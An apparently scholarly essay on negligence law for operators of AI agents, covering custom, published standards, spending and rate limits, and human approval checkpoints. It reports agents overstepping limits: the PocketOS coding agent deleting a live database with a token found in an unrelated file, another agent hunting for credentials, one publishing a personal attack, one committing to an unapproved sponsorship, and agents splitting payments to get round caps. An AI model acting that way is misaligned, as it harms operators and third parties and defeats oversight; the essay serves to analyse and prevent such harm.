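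Custom means what others in the same business normally do. It is persuasive because a whole industry is unlikely to be careless, and because it shows that a precaution is practical. An earlier opinion by Hand, abridged in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, sets the limits of custom. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast missed forecasts of a gale because neither had a working radio receiver. Masters of other tows heard the forecasts and took shelter. The two tugs carried on, and two barges sank off New Jersey.

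In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tugs without working radios unseaworthy, even though only one towing company supplied radios to its tugs and the others relied on sets their crews owned. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an adequate radio cost little and offered great protection. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

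This makes it risky for an operator to argue in its defense that everybody lets agents work this way. The practice may not even be settled, since VentureBeat's figures on unsupervised changes to live systems fell sharply in a month. Deletion caps are probably the closest equivalent to the radios, because they are cheap and some companies already use them.

A company's own rules are evidence too. New York City had a written rule that generally required two pilots in the ferry's pilothouse, but its director of ferry operations did not enforce it. The court found the city negligent because it had no other policy in force that would have kept a second person on watch. Breaking the two-pilot rule was not itself negligent, because the court thought the rule stricter than reasonable care required. This approach is sensible, because if every strict policy automatically became a legal duty, companies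 would have a reason to write weak ones. Still, an operator that requires approval for every deletion but lets staff switch the approvals off gives a claimant strong evidence of negligence.

### Published standards for agents

Published standards can help show how much supervision is reasonable while custom is unsettled. The most detailed official standard for agents is Singapore's framework. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as the first of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

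The framework has four parts. Before using an agent, an organisation should assess the risks and restrict the tools and systems the agent can reach. It should make particular people accountable and require their approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It should test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it. Finally, it should tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for.

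IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". This fits the hosting example, in which caps and approval were worth their cost but round-the-clock watching was not. However, the framework sets no figures for caps or for how much an agent may spend without approval, so a court would still have to decide these for the particular business.

Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI is voluntary. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A court in Singapore or elsewhere could treat the framework as evidence of what a careful operator would have known and done, but whether an operator followed it would not by itself settle whether there was a breach.

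In the US, the main source of standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework covers AI in general and is also voluntary. In February 2026 NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on securing agents, identifying them and authorising their actions. Htin suggests that courts treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, without ruling on which standard is best. This would be easier for judges, but a company could meet a general standard and document its risk management well, yet still lack the precaution that mattered, such as a cap on deletions.

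The White House has instead sought voluntary commitments from large companies through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

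Until those standards appear, the accord offers little guidance on supervising an agent. It also concerns some of the world's richest technology companies, and a precaution that costs them almost nothing could be a serious burden for a company that manages 900 flats. The accord could matter more in a claim against one of the six. If an agent that company was running in-house harmed someone, the claimant could ask why the company had not kept its public promise.

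### Judging the operator, the AI or the product

All of this evidence helps a court compare the operator with a reasonable person in the same position. For a hosting firm, that means a reasonably careful hosting firm with the knowledge and technology available at the time. Some scholars think courts should use a different comparison for AI agents.

In *Reasonable AI* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes a negligence standard for the AI itself. A company would then answer for its AI's unreasonable conduct roughly as an employer answers for an employee's. This would help a claimant who knows the agent behaved badly but cannot find out how the company supervised it. It would also supply the standard of care that the employee analogy lacks.

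Choosing what to compare the agent with is difficult. Human staff might be worse than the agent at routine work but much better at noticing that something looks wrong. Other agents might be a fairer comparison, but if the standard rises with every new model, an agent that met it in March could fall below it by September. The approach would also weaken the link between liability and supervision. The hosting firm could be liable despite its caps and approvals if its agent performed worse than others, and a firm that did nothing to supervise an unusually reliable agent might escape liability when the agent made a disastrous mistake.

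Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper from June, would look at the design of the product. Despite its name, the "Reasonable Agent Standard" does not judge whether the agent behaved reasonably. It sets out four features that an agent's developer should build in:

- a stop for confirmation before any high-risk action
- clear information about sources and uncertainty when a person may rely on the agent's advice
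- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals

The reasoning comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what it means to act together. People who share a plan fit their parts together and adjust to one another. An agent can appear to do this without sharing the plan, so users trust it more than they should. Yao's features are meant to make the product do some of what a human partner would.

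One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at Davos. While he slept, the agent pursued that goal by agreeing to a sponsorship he had never approved, at a cost of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that asking for a speaking slot should not count as permission to spend that much, and that the product should have asked him to confirm first.

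The standard's main advantage is that it is easier to apply, because a court can check whether a product has a confirmation step or a log without working out why a neural network produced a particular output. The standard offers less guidance on operators because it is mainly for developers, although Yao would sometimes hold operators responsible too. An operator that switched off a confirmation step would struggle to blame the developer for its absence.

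But a list of features does not show how much of each is worth having. Yao counts any action that affects a third party as high-risk. Read literally, this would require the management company to confirm almost every message its repairs agent sent and almost every booking it made. The Hand formula would probably require approval only for the actions most likely to cause serious harm, such as closing a report that mentions heating. Elsewhere in the standard, Yao asks for checks in proportion to the risk, and also accepts that the standard is untested and that users may come to approve everything out of habit. For operators, the four features are probably most useful as a list of precautions to consider, each of which must still reduce the risk enough to justify its burden.

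### Whether the courts will be too late

A common objection to relying on negligence is that juries will decide what supervision was reasonable only years later, when the answer no longer matters. The shipping cases support this objection, since the appeal rulings came three years after the *Anna C* sank, about four years after the coal barges were lost, and almost four and a half years after the ferry crash. Those cases had no juries, and a jury's verdict gives even less guidance than an appeal ruling because it usually comes without reasons and does not bind the next jury.

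AI agents change much faster than barges. If the length of the tasks they can finish kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase roughly a thousandfold in three years. By the time a court ruled on an accident, few companies would still be using the agent that caused it.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law does not need to keep up in this way, because tort law already applies to new technology. Lawmakers who write special rules early have to guess how the technology will develop, and their rules may lock in early designs and protect established companies. Agencies often find such rules slow and difficult to revise, so on this view new legislation could easily become outdated before tort law does.

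Existing law already requires the hosting firm to take reasonable care, whether or not a court has ever ruled on a storage agent, and the firm can work out for itself that deletion caps are worth $10,000. Some rulings also outlast the technology they concern. *The T.J. Hooper* was about radios, but it clearly applies to other cheap safety devices.

The objection is stronger when it is less clear whether a precaution is worth its cost. The firm cannot know whether a jury would agree that human approval was worth $25,000, and without rulings to guide it, the firm may spend too much or too little. Many claims will also settle, so they will produce no rulings for other operators to learn from.

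Published standards can reduce this uncertainty because their publishers can revise them quickly. IMDA updated its framework within four months of launching it. A court hearing a case in 2030 could look at the version in force on the day of the accident, much as the ferry court borrowed the Coast Guard's rule, without waiting for precedents to develop. But Dickinson's worry about established companies applies here too. Large AI companies have a say in many of these standards and may prefer ones they already meet, so courts will need to stay willing to find, as Hand did with the tugs, that common practice was not careful enough.

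## Limiting what the agent can do and how fast

Before an agent starts work, its operator has to decide which tools, credentials and data it can access and how much money it can spend. The company that manages 900 flats might let its repairs agent read tenants' messages but not their bank details, book contractors only from an approved list, and pay invoices of up to $500. Limits like these are usually cheap, and they work even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

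### Instructions and permissions

The company could write the $500 limit into the agent's instructions, or it could set the payment system to reject anything larger. The model will usually follow an instruction, but it may misread it, lose track of it during a long job, or follow a forged message that overrides it. In all of these cases, the payment system would still reject a $5,000 invoice. In terms of the Hand formula, an instruction mainly lowers the probability of harm, while a limit in the payment system can also cap the loss.

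Permissions cannot prevent every mistake, though. An agent that can pay up to $500 can still pay a $400 invoice for work nobody did. Blycha and colleagues similarly distinguish technical access from legal authority. Current protocols can show that an agent had access to a system, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. An operator therefore also needs to give the agent instructions covering whatever access controls cannot express.

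The same paper argues that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the company revoke it. This seems too strong for an agent that only summarises documents. But if an agent can spend money or delete data, basic limits take so little effort that an operator would struggle to justify leaving them out.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had plenty of instructions. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

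On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token from an unrelated file. A single command deleted the volume in about nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

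Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not realised that it could also delete volumes. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

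When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It quoted a rule against guessing, and another against running destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the second rule did not literally cover a command to a hosting company. People who write rules for agents will often leave gaps like this, because they have to anticipate each dangerous action. The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its behaviour.

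In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, although Crane had written that they could not. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which kind of token to pick. He added that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while the same command sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands.

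Railway restored the data that weekend, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. So the lasting harm was mostly disruption, but PocketOS was lucky that Railway could recover the data.

Several limits would have helped, and some of them were outside PocketOS's control.

| Limit | Likely effect | Who could have set it |
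|---|---|---|
| Keeping the token where the agent could not read it | No deletion | PocketOS |
| A token that could only change domains | No deletion | Railway, by offering one |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | PocketOS could have reversed the deletion | Railway |
| A recent backup stored elsewhere | Deletion, but a quick recovery | PocketOS |
| A cap on commands per minute | None, because one command was enough | Either |

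Choosing one of Railway's narrower tokens might not have been enough, because the types Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for changing the live system's domains might still have allowed the agent to delete the live volume.

If one of the rental companies had sued PocketOS for negligence, the token would have been a fairly weak basis for the claim, since PocketOS did not know how powerful it was and Railway accepts that this was unclear. The lack of a separate backup would have been harder to excuse, because Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Keeping a separate copy is also an old and cheap precaution that protects against human mistakes and hardware failures as well as agents.

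Operators that knowingly grant dangerous access are in a worse position. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that was given access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

### How a rate limit reduces the loss

A rate limit does not make an agent any less likely to go wrong. It reduces how much harm the agent can do before somebody stops it:

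exposure = harmful actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until stopped

Suppose a retailer's agent starts sending $50 refunds to the wrong customers at a rate of 600 a minute, and staff take ten minutes to stop it. By then it has sent 600 × 10 × $50, or $300,000. If the payment system accepts only 20 refunds a minute, the total falls to 20 × 10 × $50, or $10,000.

This assumes that staff notice the slower stream of mistakes just as quickly, which they may not. If 20 wrong refunds a minute went unnoticed for five hours, the loss would again be $300,000. A cap on the total, such as $10,000 a day, therefore makes sense too, with the agent waiting for a person to restart it once it reaches the cap. The caps should apply to all copies of the agent combined, because thirty copies capped at 20 refunds a minute each could still send 600 a minute.

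An operator also has to choose the right unit for a rate limit. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A cap of 20 file deletions a minute would have kept the loss below 40 files in that time, but a cap of 20 commands a minute might have achieved nothing, because one command can delete an entire folder.

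PocketOS is the extreme case, because a single command did all the damage and even a limit of one command an hour would have let it through. When one action can cause that much loss, the operator has to reduce the loss or stop the agent from performing the action. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A delay works only if someone notices the deletion before it becomes final, and a separate backup doesn't help if the agent has credentials for it.

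Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a leaked medical record, and money sent to a fraudster's account may be gone within minutes. For such actions, the operator can deny the agent permission, cap the size of each action, or require human approval.

### Limits in automated share trading

Share trading has dealt with fast, faulty software for longer than most industries, and regulators have written limits into law. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, on 1 August 2012. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described it in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

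Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function that no longer kept track of whether it had filled an order. The server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out trades for them. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

In terms of the exposure formula, Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, at an average loss of about $115 per trade. No single trade did much damage, so this was the kind of accident a rate limit can contain.

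Knight had a $2 million cap on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the cap to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, as the SEC (2013) announced. This was the first case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the agency had adopted in 2010. Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to reject:

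- orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

The broker must keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control". It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies. The rule contains no figures, so a broker has to work out what limits are appropriate for its business.

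The EU's rules specify the limits in more detail. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to cap the value and volume of each order, block orders outside a set price range, and limit how many messages their systems send to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill function to immediately cancel all unexecuted orders. The automatic switch-off would probably have helped Knight most, because its router kept sending repeat orders and its staff did not know what to turn off.

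### What carries over to AI agents

The basic design carries over well to AI agents. A limit should take effect before the action, without waiting for a person, and it should cover the operator's agents as a group. The requirement of exclusive control also makes sense, because a spending cap does not reliably limit an agent that can edit it or find the password of someone who can.

Other parts are harder to transfer. Every share order has a price and a size, so a broker can measure them all in dollars, but an agent's actions have no common unit. A command to delete a volume looks much the same whether the volume holds test data or a company's only customer records. Share orders also pass through a few gateways where a broker can check them, while an agent may have dozens of tools and may find a route nobody planned for, as one did at PocketOS. One remedy is to confine the agent to a sandbox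 with only a few controlled exits. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA product, launched in September 2026, that does this and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

An agent might also look for ways around a limit, which ordinary trading software does not do. If the payment system rejects a $900 invoice because of a $500 cap, an agent trying to get the contractor paid may split the invoice into two payments of $450. A daily cap on total payments to each contractor would catch this more reliably than a cap on single payments.

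The market access rule binds brokers, including any that use AI agents to trade, but it does not apply to a property manager or a software company. A court could still borrow from it, as the ferry court did with the Coast Guard's regulation. But the court would more likely treat the rule as evidence that automatic limits are practical and that the danger of fast software has been well known since at least 2012.

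### What limits cost

A well-chosen cap rarely slows the agent down. If the retailer's agent normally issues five refunds a minute, it will seldom reach a cap of 20. After a product recall, the cap would make 1,000 refunds take 50 minutes instead of less than two, but that delay is well worth accepting to cut the exposure by $290,000.

The same cap could make an agent useless for bulk work, because moving a million records at 20 a minute would take about 35 days. For that job it would be better to copy the data first and let the agent work at full speed.

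Requiring a person to confirm each deletion has a similar problem. Abdelwahab points out that automated systems for releasing software have always relied on Railway carrying out commands immediately, and many of them would break. Delaying the deletion is less disruptive because the command still succeeds, but it means keeping data for longer, which can be awkward if a customer has asked the company to erase it.

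Narrow permissions slow the work, because an agent that lacks access has to stop and ask. At PocketOS, someone might have had to spend a few minutes on the credential problem. Very tight permissions can backfire, because staff who are interrupted often enough may give the agent broader access.

### Telling a real limit from a nominal one

A company can have a written limit that would never stop anything. Knight's $2 million cap was one, and a court could tell by asking what happened when the account exceeded it.

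Setting a limit far too high has the same effect as having no limit. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a cap of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. A single order could have equaled about 63 days of normal trading without triggering the cap. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million. A court could similarly compare an agent's cap with its activity in its busiest legitimate hour.

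A limit can also be too easy to override. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's UK trading business created a $444 billion basket of shares instead of a $58 million one. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the legal information service Better Regulation, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* records 711 alerts, of which only 65 were hard blocks, and the trader could click through the rest. The firm had no hard block on the total value of an order, although one of its own desks in New York did, which made it difficult to argue that such a block was impractical. A warning that an agent can dismiss is only an instruction, so the agent's operator should be especially wary of relying on one.

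The operator's own tests are probably the best evidence that a limit works. Knight's reviews mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An operator could instead try, in a test system, to make the agent exceed each limit in every way the operator can think of, and record which attempts the system blocked.

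Changes a defendant makes after an accident are less useful to a claimant. Merrill Lynch cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000 after the SEC started investigating. In a US negligence trial, a claimant generally cannot use such a change to prove carelessness, but can use it to show that a tighter limit was feasible if the defendant disputes this.

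## Choosing which actions need human approval

An agent can still do harm within its limits, so an operator may also want human checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's approval before taking certain actions. Checkpoints take staff time and delay the agent, and people are poor at reviewing long streams of requests. The operator therefore has to choose which actions need approval first, which a person reviews afterwards, and which a person only samples.

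### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action, how much it could cost, and whether it affects people outside the company. The company that manages 900 flats might sort its repairs agent's work like this:

| Action | Can anyone reverse it? | Possible loss | Who bears the loss | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about bin collection | Yes, with a correction | Trivial | Tenant | Monthly sample |
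| Booking an approved contractor for a routine repair | Usually, by cancelling | A call-out fee | Company | All bookings, at the end of each day |
| Paying an invoice over $500 | Often not | Thousands of dollars | Company | Approval first |
| Closing a report that mentions heating or gas | Only if someone notices in time | Serious injury or death | Tenant | Approval first |

Anyone can reopen a closed report with one click, but reopening it does not help a tenant who has already spent a January night without heating. The test is whether someone would notice the mistake early enough to prevent the harm. A person should therefore check the bookings daily, because most of the contractors' visits would already have happened by the time of a monthly review.

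Harm to outsiders needs separate attention because outsiders did not choose to rely on the agent and usually cannot stop it. Yao describes a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and did not review the post first. A blog post is free to publish and can be deleted, so an operator that considered only cost and reversibility might not have required approval for it.

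Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar way of sorting the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files within its project, because version control lets people review those edits later. Most other actions, including web requests and commands that could change other systems, go through an automated check that blocks actions such as mass deletions and turning off logs.

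The post also gives examples adapted from Anthropic's internal incidents. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching for other access tokens. The danger was already public when the agent at PocketOS did much the same a month later.

### How often people miss a dangerous request

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, a decline that researchers call a vigilance decrement.

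A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, some volunteers did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, they were more likely to miss it than volunteers who had no aid. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant followed it and ignored a clearly marked exit.

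Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a closer test, in which people were approving an agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

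The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data may do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session.

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. When an operator has a check this good, having a person approve every command as well adds very little, and the Hand formula would rarely require it.

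These results also matter for the hosting firm, because spending $25,000 a year on human approval of deletions made sense only if the reviewer stopped most of the wrong ones. A reviewer who stopped only 13.6% would prevent about $5,400 of expected harm. The firm's reviewer would probably do better, though, since deletions of client data should be much rarer than routine coding commands.

### What users do with approval prompts

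Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its August announcement. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do not agree to everything. They may pay more attention to a plan because it is easier to understand than a single command, but they may also reject plans for reasons of taste unrelated to safety.

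Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they practically allowed every command.

Users also become less cautious with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

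A more innocent explanation for some of the increase may be that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and people changed the setting to suit themselves once they knew the product, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They had partly replaced approval with watching, which can work well for edits that anyone can undo but is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

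Staff may no longer use the approval prompts that came with a product, so an operator needs to check their settings and preferably set the default centrally.

### Giving a reviewer fewer requests

Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day, four of them harmful. A person could review all 400 or only the 40 riskiest, which include three of the harmful ones.

| | All 400 requests | The 40 riskiest |
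|---|---|---|
| Time per request in an eight-hour day | 72 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Harmful requests the reviewer sees | 4 | 3 |
| Share of those the reviewer catches | 30% | 90% |
| Harmful requests caught per day | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The reviewer catches more than twice as many harmful requests while reviewing only a tenth as many requests overall. The catch rates are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. Three of the 40 requests are harmful, and catching more than 40% of those three would be enough to do better than reviewing everything.

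It matters more whether the operator can tell which requests are risky. If only two of the four harmful requests were among the 40 reviewed, the reviewer would catch 1.8 a day, still more than the 1.2 they would catch by reviewing everything. If only one were, the reviewer would catch 0.9, and reviewing everything would be better.

The other 360 requests, one of them harmful, go ahead without approval. The operator therefore needs to limit the damage these requests can do, using spending caps, narrow permissions and backups. Reviewing a sample of the unapproved requests afterwards would also show whether the ranking was missing a particular kind of harm.

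The operator could rank requests by type, as in the repairs table, or use an automated check. Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised. At those rates, the check would flag about five of the 400 requests a day, including three of the four harmful ones, and a person could examine each properly. But because 52 cases is a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

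In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A colleague who knows what the user wanted could often spot the difference. Anthropic accepts that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August announcement still recommended that people review changes to such infrastructure. A claimant could use that advice against an operator that relied on the check alone.

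### Staged oversight in Utah

An operator does not have to keep the same checkpoints forever. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets AI from a company called Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient.
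- In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a clinician.

The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that anything else goes to the company's clinicians.

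This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, because supervision is closest when the operator knows least about its mistakes. But the early stages can reveal only fairly common problems. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm, but it would be weak evidence for a dangerous drug.

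The 95% agreement target could also make the AI look better than it is. A doctor who sees the AI's prescription before deciding may accept it out of automation bias, and this would count as agreement in the pilot. Htin suggests that judges using a risk-scoring system should record their own reasoning before they see the score. Doctors could similarly write their own prescriptions for some patients before looking at the AI's.

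Who does the review also matters. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the pilot's promising early results came from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent review.

Sampling in the last stage helps measure how often the AI goes wrong, but it does little to protect individual patients. Suppose the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong. A 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Reviewing every side effect should find some of the errors that sampling misses, but only after a patient has suffered a side effect. A change to the model would be a good reason to return to the first stage, because the earlier results might no longer apply.

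Under the pilot, injured patients can still bring claims against the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

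Some critics think human checkpoints mainly protect companies. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. Memex's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and to the safety driver of a self-driving Uber.

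A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge" and argues that people predictably stop paying attention when their only job is to watch a mostly reliable system.

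Ben Green raised a broader objection in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed algorithms. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works before relying on an algorithm.

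In a civil claim, however, an operator usually gains little by blaming its own reviewer, because it is vicariously liable for that employee's carelessness. If a reviewer at the management company approves closing a heating report without reading it, the tenant can sue the company for the reviewer's mistake, as well as for giving one person 400 requests a day. Using a human reviewer may even make the claim easier, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, which is missing when only software was involved.

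The criticism is stronger when the reviewer works for someone else. A company that sells an agent with approval prompts can blame the customer's employee who clicked "yes". An operator might similarly ask its own customers to confirm the agent's actions beforehand, then argue that they share the fault. Individual reviewers also have more to fear from criminal law, since an employer cannot serve a sentence for them.

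### What a reviewer needs

The usual reply to these critics is that people can supervise agents well if they have enough time, information and authority. A reviewer with 12 minutes for each request can look up the tenant and call the contractor. One who sees only "Close report 4417 as duplicate?" has to guess, even with plenty of time. And a reviewer whose manager complains about every delay will probably stop refusing requests.

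Htin would make some of this a legal duty. Operators would have to avoid "warm body" roles, in which a person is present but has no real influence. They would also have to train staff on how the AI fails, and design systems that require active work from the reviewer and show when the AI is uncertain. Htin cites US rail rules that require training on the limits of automation, and the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned.

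Htin goes too far in treating it as a breach of duty to use a "black box" for any high-stakes task without tools for interpreting it. Someone approving a large payment needs to see the invoice, the bank details and the work order, and can often spot a false invoice from these without knowing how the model reached its decision.

The reviewer should also see the action itself, not only the agent's description of it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check because a persuasive explanation could lead the check to allow something dangerous. Such an explanation could also mislead a human reviewer.

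There is still little evidence that these measures work for AI agents. What exists comes largely from other industries and from reasoning about how people behave, and in the clearest measurements, people approving agents' commands did badly. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems reasonable for companies as well as governments, especially when a checkpoint is the main protection against serious injury.

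### Signs that a checkpoint is only nominal

A court could look for several signs that a checkpoint existed mostly on paper:

- The reviewer had only seconds for each request, or approved risky requests as quickly as routine ones.
- The reviewer could not see what the action would change or whom it could affect.
- The reviewer had no power to refuse, or managers penalised staff for delays.
- Staff could switch the checkpoint off, or had written rules that let most actions bypass it.
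- The agent could carry out the action before anyone answered.
- Nobody had trained the reviewer to recognise the agent's typical mistakes.
- The company had never tested whether its reviewers caught harmful requests.

A high approval rate is weaker evidence. In the earlier example of 400 requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 396, or 99%. A careless reviewer who refused four harmless requests and approved the four harmful ones would have the same approval rate.

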